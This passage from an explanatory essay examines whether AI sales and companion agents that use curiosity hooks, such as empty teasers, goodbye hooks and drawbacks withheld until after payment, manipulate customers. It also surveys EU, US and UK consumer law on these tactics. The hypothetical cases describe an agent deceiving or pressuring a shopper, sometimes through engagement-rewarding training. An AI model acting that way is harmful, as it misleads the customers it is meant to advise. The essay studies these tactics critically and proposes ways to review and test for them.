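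That defence assumes that the game is honest. A customer who reads "20%, 40% or 60%" may assume that the three are equally likely, which gives an average discount of 40%, or $120 off the tent. Suppose the shop actually gives 98% of customers the lowest discount, and 1% each of the others. The average is then

$$0.98\times 20\% + 0.01\times 40\% + 0.01\times 60\% = 20.6\%,$$

or about $62. The announcement is still literally true, but it now creates a false expectation, much as the empty teaser does.

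Whether Noggle and Klenk disagree about the goodbye hook depends on the details. If the "one more thing" were that the tent would arrive after Ivo's holiday, and the agent had stopped him to tell him so, Noggle would call the hook advice rather than manipulation. Klenk would still call it manipulation if the shop kept sending the line to everyone, because Ivo would just have been lucky that something useful followed it.

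Some philosophers also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In an early example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. Leaving a conversation unfinished is also awkward, though much less so than upsetting a doctor, so the goodbye hook may put slight pressure even on people who aren't curious. That would fit the many polite replies De Freitas and colleagues found in their experiment with companion apps.

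### An argument against curiosity hooks

The case for calling curiosity hooks manipulative doesn't have to begin with a definition. It can begin with what a purchase should rest on:

1. A purchase should rest on the buyer's reasons for having the product.
2. Curiosity about a fact is seldom such a reason.
3. A curiosity hook sells through curiosity.
4. So it sells by something other than the buyer's reasons.

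To show that the hook is manipulative, the argument also needs the premise that selling by something other than the buyer's reasons is manipulation. This premise is the weakest part of the argument, but the other parts also need some revision.

#### What a purchase should rest on

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds that would support the first premise. The first, from Kant's ethics, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second, about welfare, is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so they are likely to end up worse off if outsiders steer their choices. Ivo needs the shop's knowledge of tents, but he is in a better position to weigh it because he knows better than the shop how often he camps and how much he dislikes resealing seams.

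Susser and colleagues regard the threat to autonomy as a deeper harm than the loss of money. But the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices. She adds that an autonomous person wouldn't want to be rid of all manipulation, because courtship, for example, often involves a good deal of it. One reply in defence of autonomy, given in the encyclopedia, is that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the goals they have chosen. Hiding the drawback does this to Ivo, who chose the tent because he thought it needed no upkeep.

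Taken literally, however, the premise is too strict. Even an ordinary discount is a reason to buy a tent now rather than a reason to have one. The shoppers who picked up vegetables to get the punchline of a joke were also buying partly for fun, and it would be fussy to object. A better premise would allow any reason buyers would themselves accept for spending the money, including a low price or entertainment.

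#### Truth and mystery

Curious people want to know whatever has caught their attention, so they can long for useless facts and ignore useful ones, as the earlier comparison of curiosity with the value of information showed. Ivo may wonder for ten minutes about the maker's secret without asking about the seams. This weakens one reply to the second premise, which is that curious people want to find out the truth, whereas guilt and fear can make people stop thinking. That difference is real, and it explains why a teaser seems more respectful than a guilt trip.

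Curiosity about a relevant fact is a good reason to ask about it. If Ivo wonders how the tent stays dry, he should find out, but his curiosity isn't a reason to buy the tent before he has the answer.

A stronger reply is that mystery can be part of what people are buying. Someone who buys a detective novel doesn't want to know the ending yet, and would get less for their money if the shop printed the murderer's name on the cover. People who order a mystery box may also want the surprise. Their curiosity is then a reason for having the product, so the premise doesn't apply. One test is whether the customer would object to learning the answer before paying. The novel reader would, and the mystery box buyer might, although they would probably like to know roughly what the contents are worth. Ivo, by contrast, wouldn't mind hearing about his seams before paying.

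The premise is only that curiosity is "seldom" a reason for having a product, so these exceptions don't refute it. The premise is more plausible for tents than for novels, magic shows or wrapped gifts.

#### How a hook leads to a sale

Whether a hook sells through curiosity itself is an empirical question. Experiments by Kupor and colleagues suggest that curiosity may just keep Ivo in the conversation until he hears facts that give him a good reason to buy.

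But if Ivo can get the answer only by paying, curiosity may push him directly towards the checkout. An agent could do this by promising to reveal the maker's secret in the order confirmation. Sevilla and Meyer found that people liked a car more when it was half hidden. If that extra liking can last until payment, curiosity could help to sell a tent even after the agent had answered every question, and the premise would then apply to hooks that look harmless.

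On present evidence, the premise is most plausible when payment buys the answer.

#### The missing premise

Appealing to something other than a buyer's reasons for buying isn't always manipulation. If it were, an agent's friendly tone and a flattering photograph of the tent at sunset would both be manipulative. The encyclopedia raises the same problem for theories that equate manipulation with non-rational influence. For instance, vivid pictures of the dangers of smoking may teach people nothing new, but they aren't obviously manipulative.

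A narrower premise works better. Jason Hanna describes manipulation, or at least some kinds of it, as intentional non-rational influence that makes a person's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo similarly holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. One objection in the encyclopedia is that philosophers recognise many kinds of reasons, so such accounts have to specify which ones they mean. This is less of a problem in a shop than in politics, because most of the reasons come from the customer's own purposes and budget.

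On this narrower premise, a hook is wrong if it leads the customer to decide worse than they would have without it. Making Ivo pay $300 to hear an irrelevant story would probably lead him to a worse decision. Asking him to guess how the tent stays dry, and then telling him, probably wouldn't, and might help him remember the answer. The goodbye hook falls between these cases because it doesn't obviously make him worse at judging tents, but it interferes with his decision to leave, which was also his to make.

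Sellers can fairly defend a placard or a mystery discount by saying that adults know sellers use tactics. Sunstein makes a similar point about car advertisements, where everyone knows that the company wants to sell cars and people accept some appeals that don't engage reflection. But a customer who knows this may still not know which tactic an agent is using now. Ivo opened the chat window to ask about rain, so he hadn't agreed to bluffing the way poker players do. Patricia Greenspan holds that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. A market trader who shouts "You'll never guess what's in this box!" doesn't break any terms that people expected him to keep. An agent that introduces itself as a tent adviser has promised advice, so the same tactic can break its terms with the customer.

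### An agent that adapts and has no ordinary intentions

Several of these accounts depend on what the manipulator intends. Sunstein's requires an intentional manipulator, so cold weather can't manipulate anyone, however strongly it affects their choices. Noggle's requires a manipulator with beliefs about what would be ideal for the person being influenced. Nobody has established that a language model has intentions or beliefs in this sense.

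Whether an AI agent has intentions of its own often doesn't matter, because a person supplied the intention. If a shop instructs its agent to send a teaser whenever a customer says goodbye, the shop is using the agent much as it would use a leaflet. The question is harder when the agent learned to tease customers with hints because its training rewarded getting replies, and nobody at the company planned it.

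The encyclopedia describes several possible responses. One could say that manipulation requires no intention, or that it does and so the agent isn't manipulating anyone. One could also say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence only resembles manipulation. Or one could blame developers for not taking enough care to prevent it. Baron's work supports this last response, because she thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A company that rewards long conversations without reading any of them seems reckless. If it reads them, finds teasers and changes nothing, it can hardly claim that it didn't intend them.

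Klenk's account seems to suit machines better, since its test for manipulation is a lack of concern rather than a plan to mislead. But Klenk also suggested in 2021 that most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons, and so might be unable to influence people without manipulating them. If that were right, an agent that told Ivo the plain fact about the inner tent would be manipulating him, although a human assistant who used the same words wouldn't be. The suggestion is also harder to defend now that models can explain at length why a particular customer should or shouldn't buy something.

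The useful part of Klenk's account is whether the agent would have sent the hook even if it had nothing useful to add, and a shop can test this without settling what a model understands. A human seller can only be asked, but a shop can rerun its agent with different facts. Suppose it simulates 1,000 conversations in which a customer says goodbye before hearing a fact that matters, such as a late delivery, and 1,000 in which the remaining fact is trivial, such as an extra colour. An agent that sends the hook in 70% of the first group and 5% of the second is responding to what customers need to know. One that sends it in 60% of both groups is doing so for some other reason. These figures are invented, but a shop could run the test before any customer used the agent.

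Some of the objections are stronger when an agent adapts to one person. Susser and colleagues define online manipulation partly by its targeting of weaknesses, and an agent can look for a person's weaknesses during the conversation. But the agent can use what Ivo says about getting soaked in Wales to recommend a drier tent as well as to choose a teaser, so a rule against personalisation would also prevent useful advice.

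Personalized teasers also weaken the argument that adults know how these sales tactics work. When thousands of people see the same headline, they can warn each other about it or make fun of it. If an agent writes a different teaser for each customer, a customer's friends can't tell him what to expect, and he may never learn that the teaser that held his attention was tailored to him.

An AI agent can be easier to investigate than a person. Noggle doubted that a ban on manipulation could be enforced, because enforcement would require knowing what the manipulator believed and hoped to achieve. A shop's agent leaves a complete record of what it wrote, and the shop has the agent's instructions. These records won't reveal everything the model learned in training, but a manager seldom has as much evidence about what a human assistant was trying to do.

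### Questions for reviewing a transcript

A reviewer can assess an agent's conversations without choosing between the definitions of manipulation. Barnhill argues that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that makes people complain and asking whether it is a problem. A reviewer can find most of the likely complaints about curiosity tactics by asking five questions.

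**Is the gap real?** The reviewer should check that the promised fact exists and matches its description. "A secret its maker has never advertised" is false if the feature appears on the maker's website. If the gap isn't real, the agent has deceived the customer, regardless of the answers to the other questions.

**Does the answer matter to the purchase?** It matters if it could change whether the customer buys, which product they choose or what they would pay. The reviewer should judge this from what the customer said, since upkeep matters more to Ivo than to someone who enjoys repairing tents. The reviewer should also look for relevant facts that the agent never mentioned, because the most serious omission may be one the customer never noticed, and a search for teasers won't find it.

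One test for manipulation is whether the agent could give the answer now. Sometimes it has a good reason to wait, such as needing to know a customer's height before it can tell him whether he will fit in a tent. If it already has the answer and asks him to guess, it is delaying to make him curious. That isn't always wrong, but the more the answer matters, the better the agent's reason for delaying needs to be.

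**What does the customer have to give up to get the missing information?** They may have to send one more message, miss a bus, share an email address or buy a tent. The reviewer should count everything the customer actually gave up, including time spent waiting. If the customer learns of a drawback only after paying, a refund returns the money, but they still have to pack up the tent and send it back.

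**Would customers resent the tactic if it were explained to them?** The reviewer can describe the tactic in a sentence and imagine reading it to the customer. The customer may not mind hearing "We kept your discount secret because people enjoy the suspense", but would mind hearing "We kept quiet about the seams because you might not have bought the tent". Sunstein thinks that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. A tactic isn't manipulative just because explaining it would stop it working, since explaining a joke or a magic trick also spoils it without making anyone feel betrayed. Reviewers who work for the shop may underestimate how much customers would resent a tactic, so it would be better to ask some customers.

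| Case | Real gap? | Matters to the purchase? | Could be given now? | Cost of closing it | Survives explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain fact | Yes, until the agent answers | Yes | Yes, and it is | None | Yes |
| B: mystery discount | Yes, if the odds are honest | Yes | Yes | A visit to the checkout | Probably |
| C: hidden drawback | Yes, but Ivo doesn't know of it | Yes | Yes | $300, or the trouble of a return | No |
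| D: empty teaser | No | There is no answer | There is no answer | Wasted time | No |
| E: goodbye hook | Yes | Hardly | Yes | A minute or two, perhaps the bus | Probably not |

Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake. With both the mystery discount and the hidden drawback, the agent withholds something important that it could reveal at once. But Ivo risks nothing to learn his discount, whereas he has to buy the tent to learn about its seams.

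The questions can also show how to fix a conversation. In the longer of Ivo's two chats about rain, the gap in his knowledge was real and the answer mattered to him, but the agent could have answered at once. He lost only a few minutes, so "manipulation" may be too strong a word. The shop could still have the agent ask him to guess why the tent stays dry, as long as the agent explains the inner tent in its next message.

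## What consumer law says about withheld information and teasers

Consumer law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom generally forbids sellers from inventing facts or hiding those that would change a customer's decision. A true teaser about something trivial is usually lawful, even if it keeps a customer in a conversation they were trying to leave. The general consumer laws don't mention curiosity, so regulators and courts would judge a teaser under broader rules on deception, omissions and pressure.

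### Material information in the European Union

The main EU rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. They apply to any business that targets EU consumers, even one based outside the EU, as the European Commission notes in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), its proposal to replace the directive.

Under Article 7, a seller commits a misleading omission by leaving out material information if the omission is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Information is material if the average consumer needs it, in context, to make an informed purchase decision. This test is close to the value of information, so a seller can normally leave out a fact that couldn't change what customers buy or pay.

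Information that arrives too late also counts as omitted. If a shop first mentions yearly seam repairs in the order confirmation, it can't use that mention as a defence. When an offer shows a product and its price, the directive always treats some facts as material, including the product's main characteristics and the total price.

EU consumer law describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice added that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. A lawyer could use the ruling to argue that a curiosity hook distorts the choices of careful people too. But the case concerned loans offered together with insurance, and a court would probably want evidence about the particular hook.

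Courts apply a more protective standard if a seller could foresee that a practice would mainly affect people who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". This list doesn't include loneliness or being in a hurry.

The directive covers an AI agent's messages even if the agent writes something different to every customer. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled against a Hungarian cable company that had given one man a wrong date, so that he briefly had to pay two providers. It didn't matter that the mistake was unintentional or that it affected only one customer. A shop therefore couldn't excuse its agent's false teaser by showing that nobody planned it, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether a language model can have intentions.

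The directive also bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice. In 2019 the Court of Justice considered a Polish phone company whose customers had to sign their contracts while a courier waited. The court held that this wasn't aggressive in itself, but would be if the courier made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking. A single "before you go" probably puts less pressure on Ivo than a courier at his door. Ten in a row might count as aggressive, since persistence is one of the factors courts must consider.

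All these general rules depend on a "transactional decision", which the directive defines mainly as a decision about buying, paying for or keeping a product. The Court of Justice has extended this to closely related choices, such as entering a shop to look for an advertised laptop. The Commission's non-binding 2021 guidance goes further and includes the decision to continue using an online service.

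### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, a regulator must establish all three of the ban's main elements.

The first condition is that the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They note that a system can pick up such techniques in training, so the word "purposefully" may not protect a company whose agent learned to tease by itself. An empty teaser is deceptive, and a hook that an agent sends to everyone who tries to leave is at least arguably manipulative.

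The second element is distortion of behaviour. The technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make one they wouldn't have made otherwise. Hiding the tent's yearly repairs from a customer who asked for one without upkeep could easily qualify.

Most complaints about sales agents would fail on the last element, significant harm. The decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Under the guidelines, this includes financial and psychological harm, and whether the harm is significant depends partly on how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the person is. Spending $300 on a tent that the shop will take back is unlikely to be enough. An agent that talked people in debt into a series of expensive purchases would be more likely to break the rule.

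The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions if it is transparent and lets people judge accurate information for themselves. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices aren't harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. An agent that asks Ivo to guess how a tent stays dry and then tells him is therefore safe. The law firm Goodwin (2025) judged that chatbots and customer-service assistants mostly have minimal obligations under the Act. The main one is in Article 50, which requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

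### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and if what misleads them is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product.

Two parts of the statement count against sellers who use false teasers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. It also holds that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if customers learn the truth before they pay. This rule comes from cases in which door-to-door sales representatives lied about why they were visiting to get into people's homes.

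Withholding information is harder to challenge than lying. Ivo has told the agent that he wants a tent that needs no upkeep. If the agent recommends a tent without saying that it needs upkeep, he can reasonably infer that it needs none. The agent has then told him a half-truth, which the FTC could treat as deception. If he had never mentioned upkeep, and nothing the agent wrote created an impression about it, the omission might not be deceptive. In 1984 the FTC decided that a tractor maker had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray out of the tank.

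A practice is unfair if it meets a three-part test. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. A small harm to each of many people can add up to substantial injury. In the experiment with a companion chatbot, a goodbye hook kept people talking for an average of 82 seconds longer. If a shop's hook had the same effect on a million customers, they would lose

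$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\times 82}{3600}\approx 22{,}800\ \text{hours}$$

between them. Even so, the FTC would struggle to show unfairness, because each of them could have avoided the loss by closing the window.

The FTC has used these powers against dark patterns. A 2022 FTC staff report lists designs that hide or delay material information among them. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. An FTC staff attorney also warned about chatbots in 2023, writing that people should know if an AI's answer is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

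In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots, such as how they make money from user engagement. The orders were part of a study, and the FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

Several states require businesses to disclose that they are using a bot. Since 2019, it has been illegal in California to use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. In Maine, a business must disclose its chatbot if a reasonable consumer could mistake it for a person, and in Utah it must do so when a customer clearly asks. These laws don't restrict teasers. Disclosure might also have little effect, since many people in the book experiment still picked sponsored books when those books were labeled.

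California and New York also regulate companion chatbots. New York requires operators to remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a human. California requires similar reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. An early draft of the California law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. Both states exclude bots that businesses use only for customer service, so the outdoor shop's agent would probably be exempt.

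### The United Kingdom's stricter rule on omissions

The UK replaced its version of the EU rules in April 2025 with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Like the old rules, the new ones ban misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices. But a seller now breaks the law if an offer that shows a product and its price leaves out certain material information, such as the product's main characteristics or the total price, whether or not the omission affects anyone's decision. Under the EU directive, a regulator has to show that the omission was likely to affect a decision.

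Vulnerability is also broader under the UK Act and can come from a person's circumstances, which could include bereavement or perhaps loneliness. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide cases without going to court and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. It opened its first cases in November 2025, against eight companies, over matters such as hidden fees and misleading time limits on sales, but none concerned a chatbot.

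### Products sold as mysteries

Mystery products are lawful in many places if customers know that they are buying a mystery and have an honest idea of what they might get. In 2023, China's national market regulator issued unusually detailed guidelines for blind boxes, which are sealed packages, often containing a toy from a series, that buyers can't inspect before buying. Sellers should publish the possible items, what they are worth and the odds of getting the rare ones. They must not secretly change the odds or sell blind boxes to children under eight. The guidelines also encourage sellers to cap how much a customer can spend and to guarantee the wanted item after a certain number of purchases.

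In the United States, the FTC has applied its general rules to loot boxes, which are mystery items in video games. In January 2025, the publisher of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle allegations that included misleading players about the odds and cost of winning rare prizes. The settlement requires the company to disclose the odds and bars it from selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent.

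The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would also require sellers of paid loot boxes to disclose the odds. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the law would ban sales to anyone under 18 and let adults switch loot boxes off. These rules are for games, so they wouldn't cover a $10 mystery item from a gift shop.

Ivo's mystery discount carries less risk than any of these, because he sees the final price before he pays. The announcement could still be unlawful if nearly everyone got the lowest discount, because the EU directive covers even accurate statements if their overall presentation is likely to deceive people.

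### The five cases under current law

No court has ruled on the five cases from the discussion of manipulation, so the table gives likely results. The results in the Article 5(1)(a) column would apply only in the EU.

| Case | EU and UK rules on unfair practices | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | US, Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent says at once how the inner tent stays dry | Lawful: true and on time | Lawful: ordinary persuasion | Lawful: misleads nobody |
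| B: the shop hides the size of a discount until the checkout | Lawful if the odds aren't misleading, since Ivo sees the price before he pays | Lawful: no significant harm | Lawful on the same condition |
| C: the agent mentions yearly seam repairs only after payment | Unlawful: material information arrives too late | Probably lawful: too little harm | Probably deceptive, because Ivo had asked for a tent without upkeep |
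| D: the agent mentions a secret that doesn't exist | Unlawful if it is likely to affect a transactional decision | Probably lawful: deceptive, but too little harm | Probably deceptive: an explicit false claim, presumed material |
| E: the agent delays Ivo's goodbye to mention that the tent comes in green | Probably lawful: a true remark and slight pressure | Lawful: no significant harm | Probably lawful: little injury, and easy to avoid |

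The hidden drawback is the clearest violation, although the agent never made Ivo curious about the seams. The empty teaser is nearly as clear a violation in the United States. In Europe, a regulator would also have to connect the teaser to a transactional decision. That connection would be easy to show if Ivo bought the tent to find out its secret. If he asked about the secret, got no proper answer and left, the regulator would have to argue that asking was a transactional decision.

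The goodbye hook probably breaks none of these rules. Colour rarely matters to someone buying a tent for its waterproofing, and the agent told the truth about it. The rules are also built around purchases, and Ivo loses a few minutes and perhaps misses his bus, but he doesn't spend money or sign anything.

A tactic that is much easier to call manipulative may also be lawful. Suppose the agent promises Ivo that his order confirmation will include a story about the tent's designer. The story is true but irrelevant, and Ivo pays $300 for the tent partly to read it. The shop described the tent accurately, and he knew he had to pay first. Unless the agent exaggerated the story or pressed him very hard, he would have little basis for a legal complaint.

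### Enforcement against teasers and chatbots

No regulator or court appears to have penalised a company because its chatbot used curiosity to sell something or keep someone talking. The closest cases involve automated messages in apps.

In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney took action against NGL, an app for receiving anonymous messages. They alleged that it sent users fake messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then offered to reveal the senders for up to $9.99 a week. Users who paid got only hints, such as the time of the message. NGL agreed to pay $5 million to settle these and other allegations. NGL created an information gap and charged users to close it without giving them the answer, but the practice was easy to challenge because the senders didn't exist.

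An earlier case against Match, the dating site, was less successful. The FTC alleged in 2019 that Match had sent people advertisements about messages from admirers when it had reason to suspect that the admirers were fraudsters. People had to subscribe to read the messages. They bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of getting such an advertisement, though some would surely have subscribed anyway. In 2022 a court dismissed these claims, partly because American law shields websites from liability for content from their users. A shop might find this defence harder to use if its own agent wrote the teasers. Match paid $14 million in 2025 to settle the FTC's remaining claims.

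Most cases about chatbots have concerned problems other than withheld information and teasers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion app, €5 million over its handling of personal data and its failure to check users' ages. Companion platforms have also settled five lawsuits over deaths, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

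One complaint does describe a curiosity tactic. In January 2025, advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika, alleging, among other things, that it showed users blurred "romantic" pictures that led to a paid subscription offer when clicked. The allegation is unproven, and anyone can file such a complaint.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It isn't law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position on it yet, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force. Goodwin estimated in 2025 that it might enter into force by late 2027, so shops may not have to comply before late 2028.

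The Act would replace the 2005 directive but keep its rules on omissions and aggressive practices. It would add a ban, in Article 10, on any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Ten dark patterns would be unlawful in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists fake notifications and repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision among them, and *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) lists creating an impression of scarcity. Neither account lists teasers, but NGL's fake messages could count as fake notifications, and an agent that answered every goodbye with a new hook might be repeatedly trying to get the user to reverse a decision.

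The change that matters most for engagement is in Article 3. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the article would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision. This would turn the Commission's non-binding interpretation into law, so a regulator could challenge a tactic that takes up only people's time. The regulator would still have to show that the tactic was unfair, and a tent shop could argue that its chat window is not a service that people "continue to use".

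Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let people switch them off. According to a Chinese newspaper article, 张's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026), the AI systems covered are those that prolong use by simulating a relationship. That would probably include an AI companion that offers a selfie to a user who is leaving, but not a shop's agent that mentions a green tent.

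Another proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would go further for minors. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), its Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid features likely to create emotional dependency. By default, the chatbots also couldn't reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except for safety, so they couldn't base a teaser on a wet camping trip a child had described the week before. But Roeingh points out that providers would have to predict when attachment turns into dependency, which may become clear only after months.

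### Whether new rules are needed

Supporters of new rules argue that the existing ones are too slow and too vague. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, concedes that consumer law often bans deceptive design already, but says that the practices have spread while regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. With a blacklist, regulators would only need to show that a company used a listed practice. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement, which suggests that companies won't abandon it voluntarily. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the definition of the average consumer should change because anyone can be vulnerable online.

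The Commission also argues for the Act on economic grounds, estimating that it would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time. The reported continuing cost to businesses is €678 million a year. But the savings estimate covers everything in the Act, including measures on subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and doesn't show that restricting teasers would save anyone much.

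The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), an American think tank that opposes the rules on addictive design, argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that its definition could cover books and television. The second objection applies to teasers, since a chapter that ends on a cliffhanger also encourages people to continue. The lack of clinical evidence is less important here, because a goodbye hook can waste the time of people who aren't addicted to anything. The experiments with companion chatbots tested this directly.

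Another objection is that regulators should enforce the laws they have. The Commission reviewed three consumer directives and concluded that they remain relevant and that their broad principles work for a varied market. It also said that insufficient enforcement weakens consumer protection, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. A new ban wouldn't fix weak enforcement, and Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, quotes the consumer group Euroconsumers making a similar point.

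This objection is persuasive for sales agents that lie or hide a drawback, because those tactics are already unlawful and would be fairly easy to prove from the shop's records if regulators asked for transcripts. New rules would add more protection against teasers that are true but trivial, particularly if the law came to treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision.

A setting to turn such hooks off seems a poor remedy. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the proposed controls to cookie banners, which frustrated people without giving them much protection. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and people's experience. Someone who uses a companion app every day might look for the setting, but Ivo, who buys a tent once in ten years, would probably encounter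 the hook before he knew he could turn it off.
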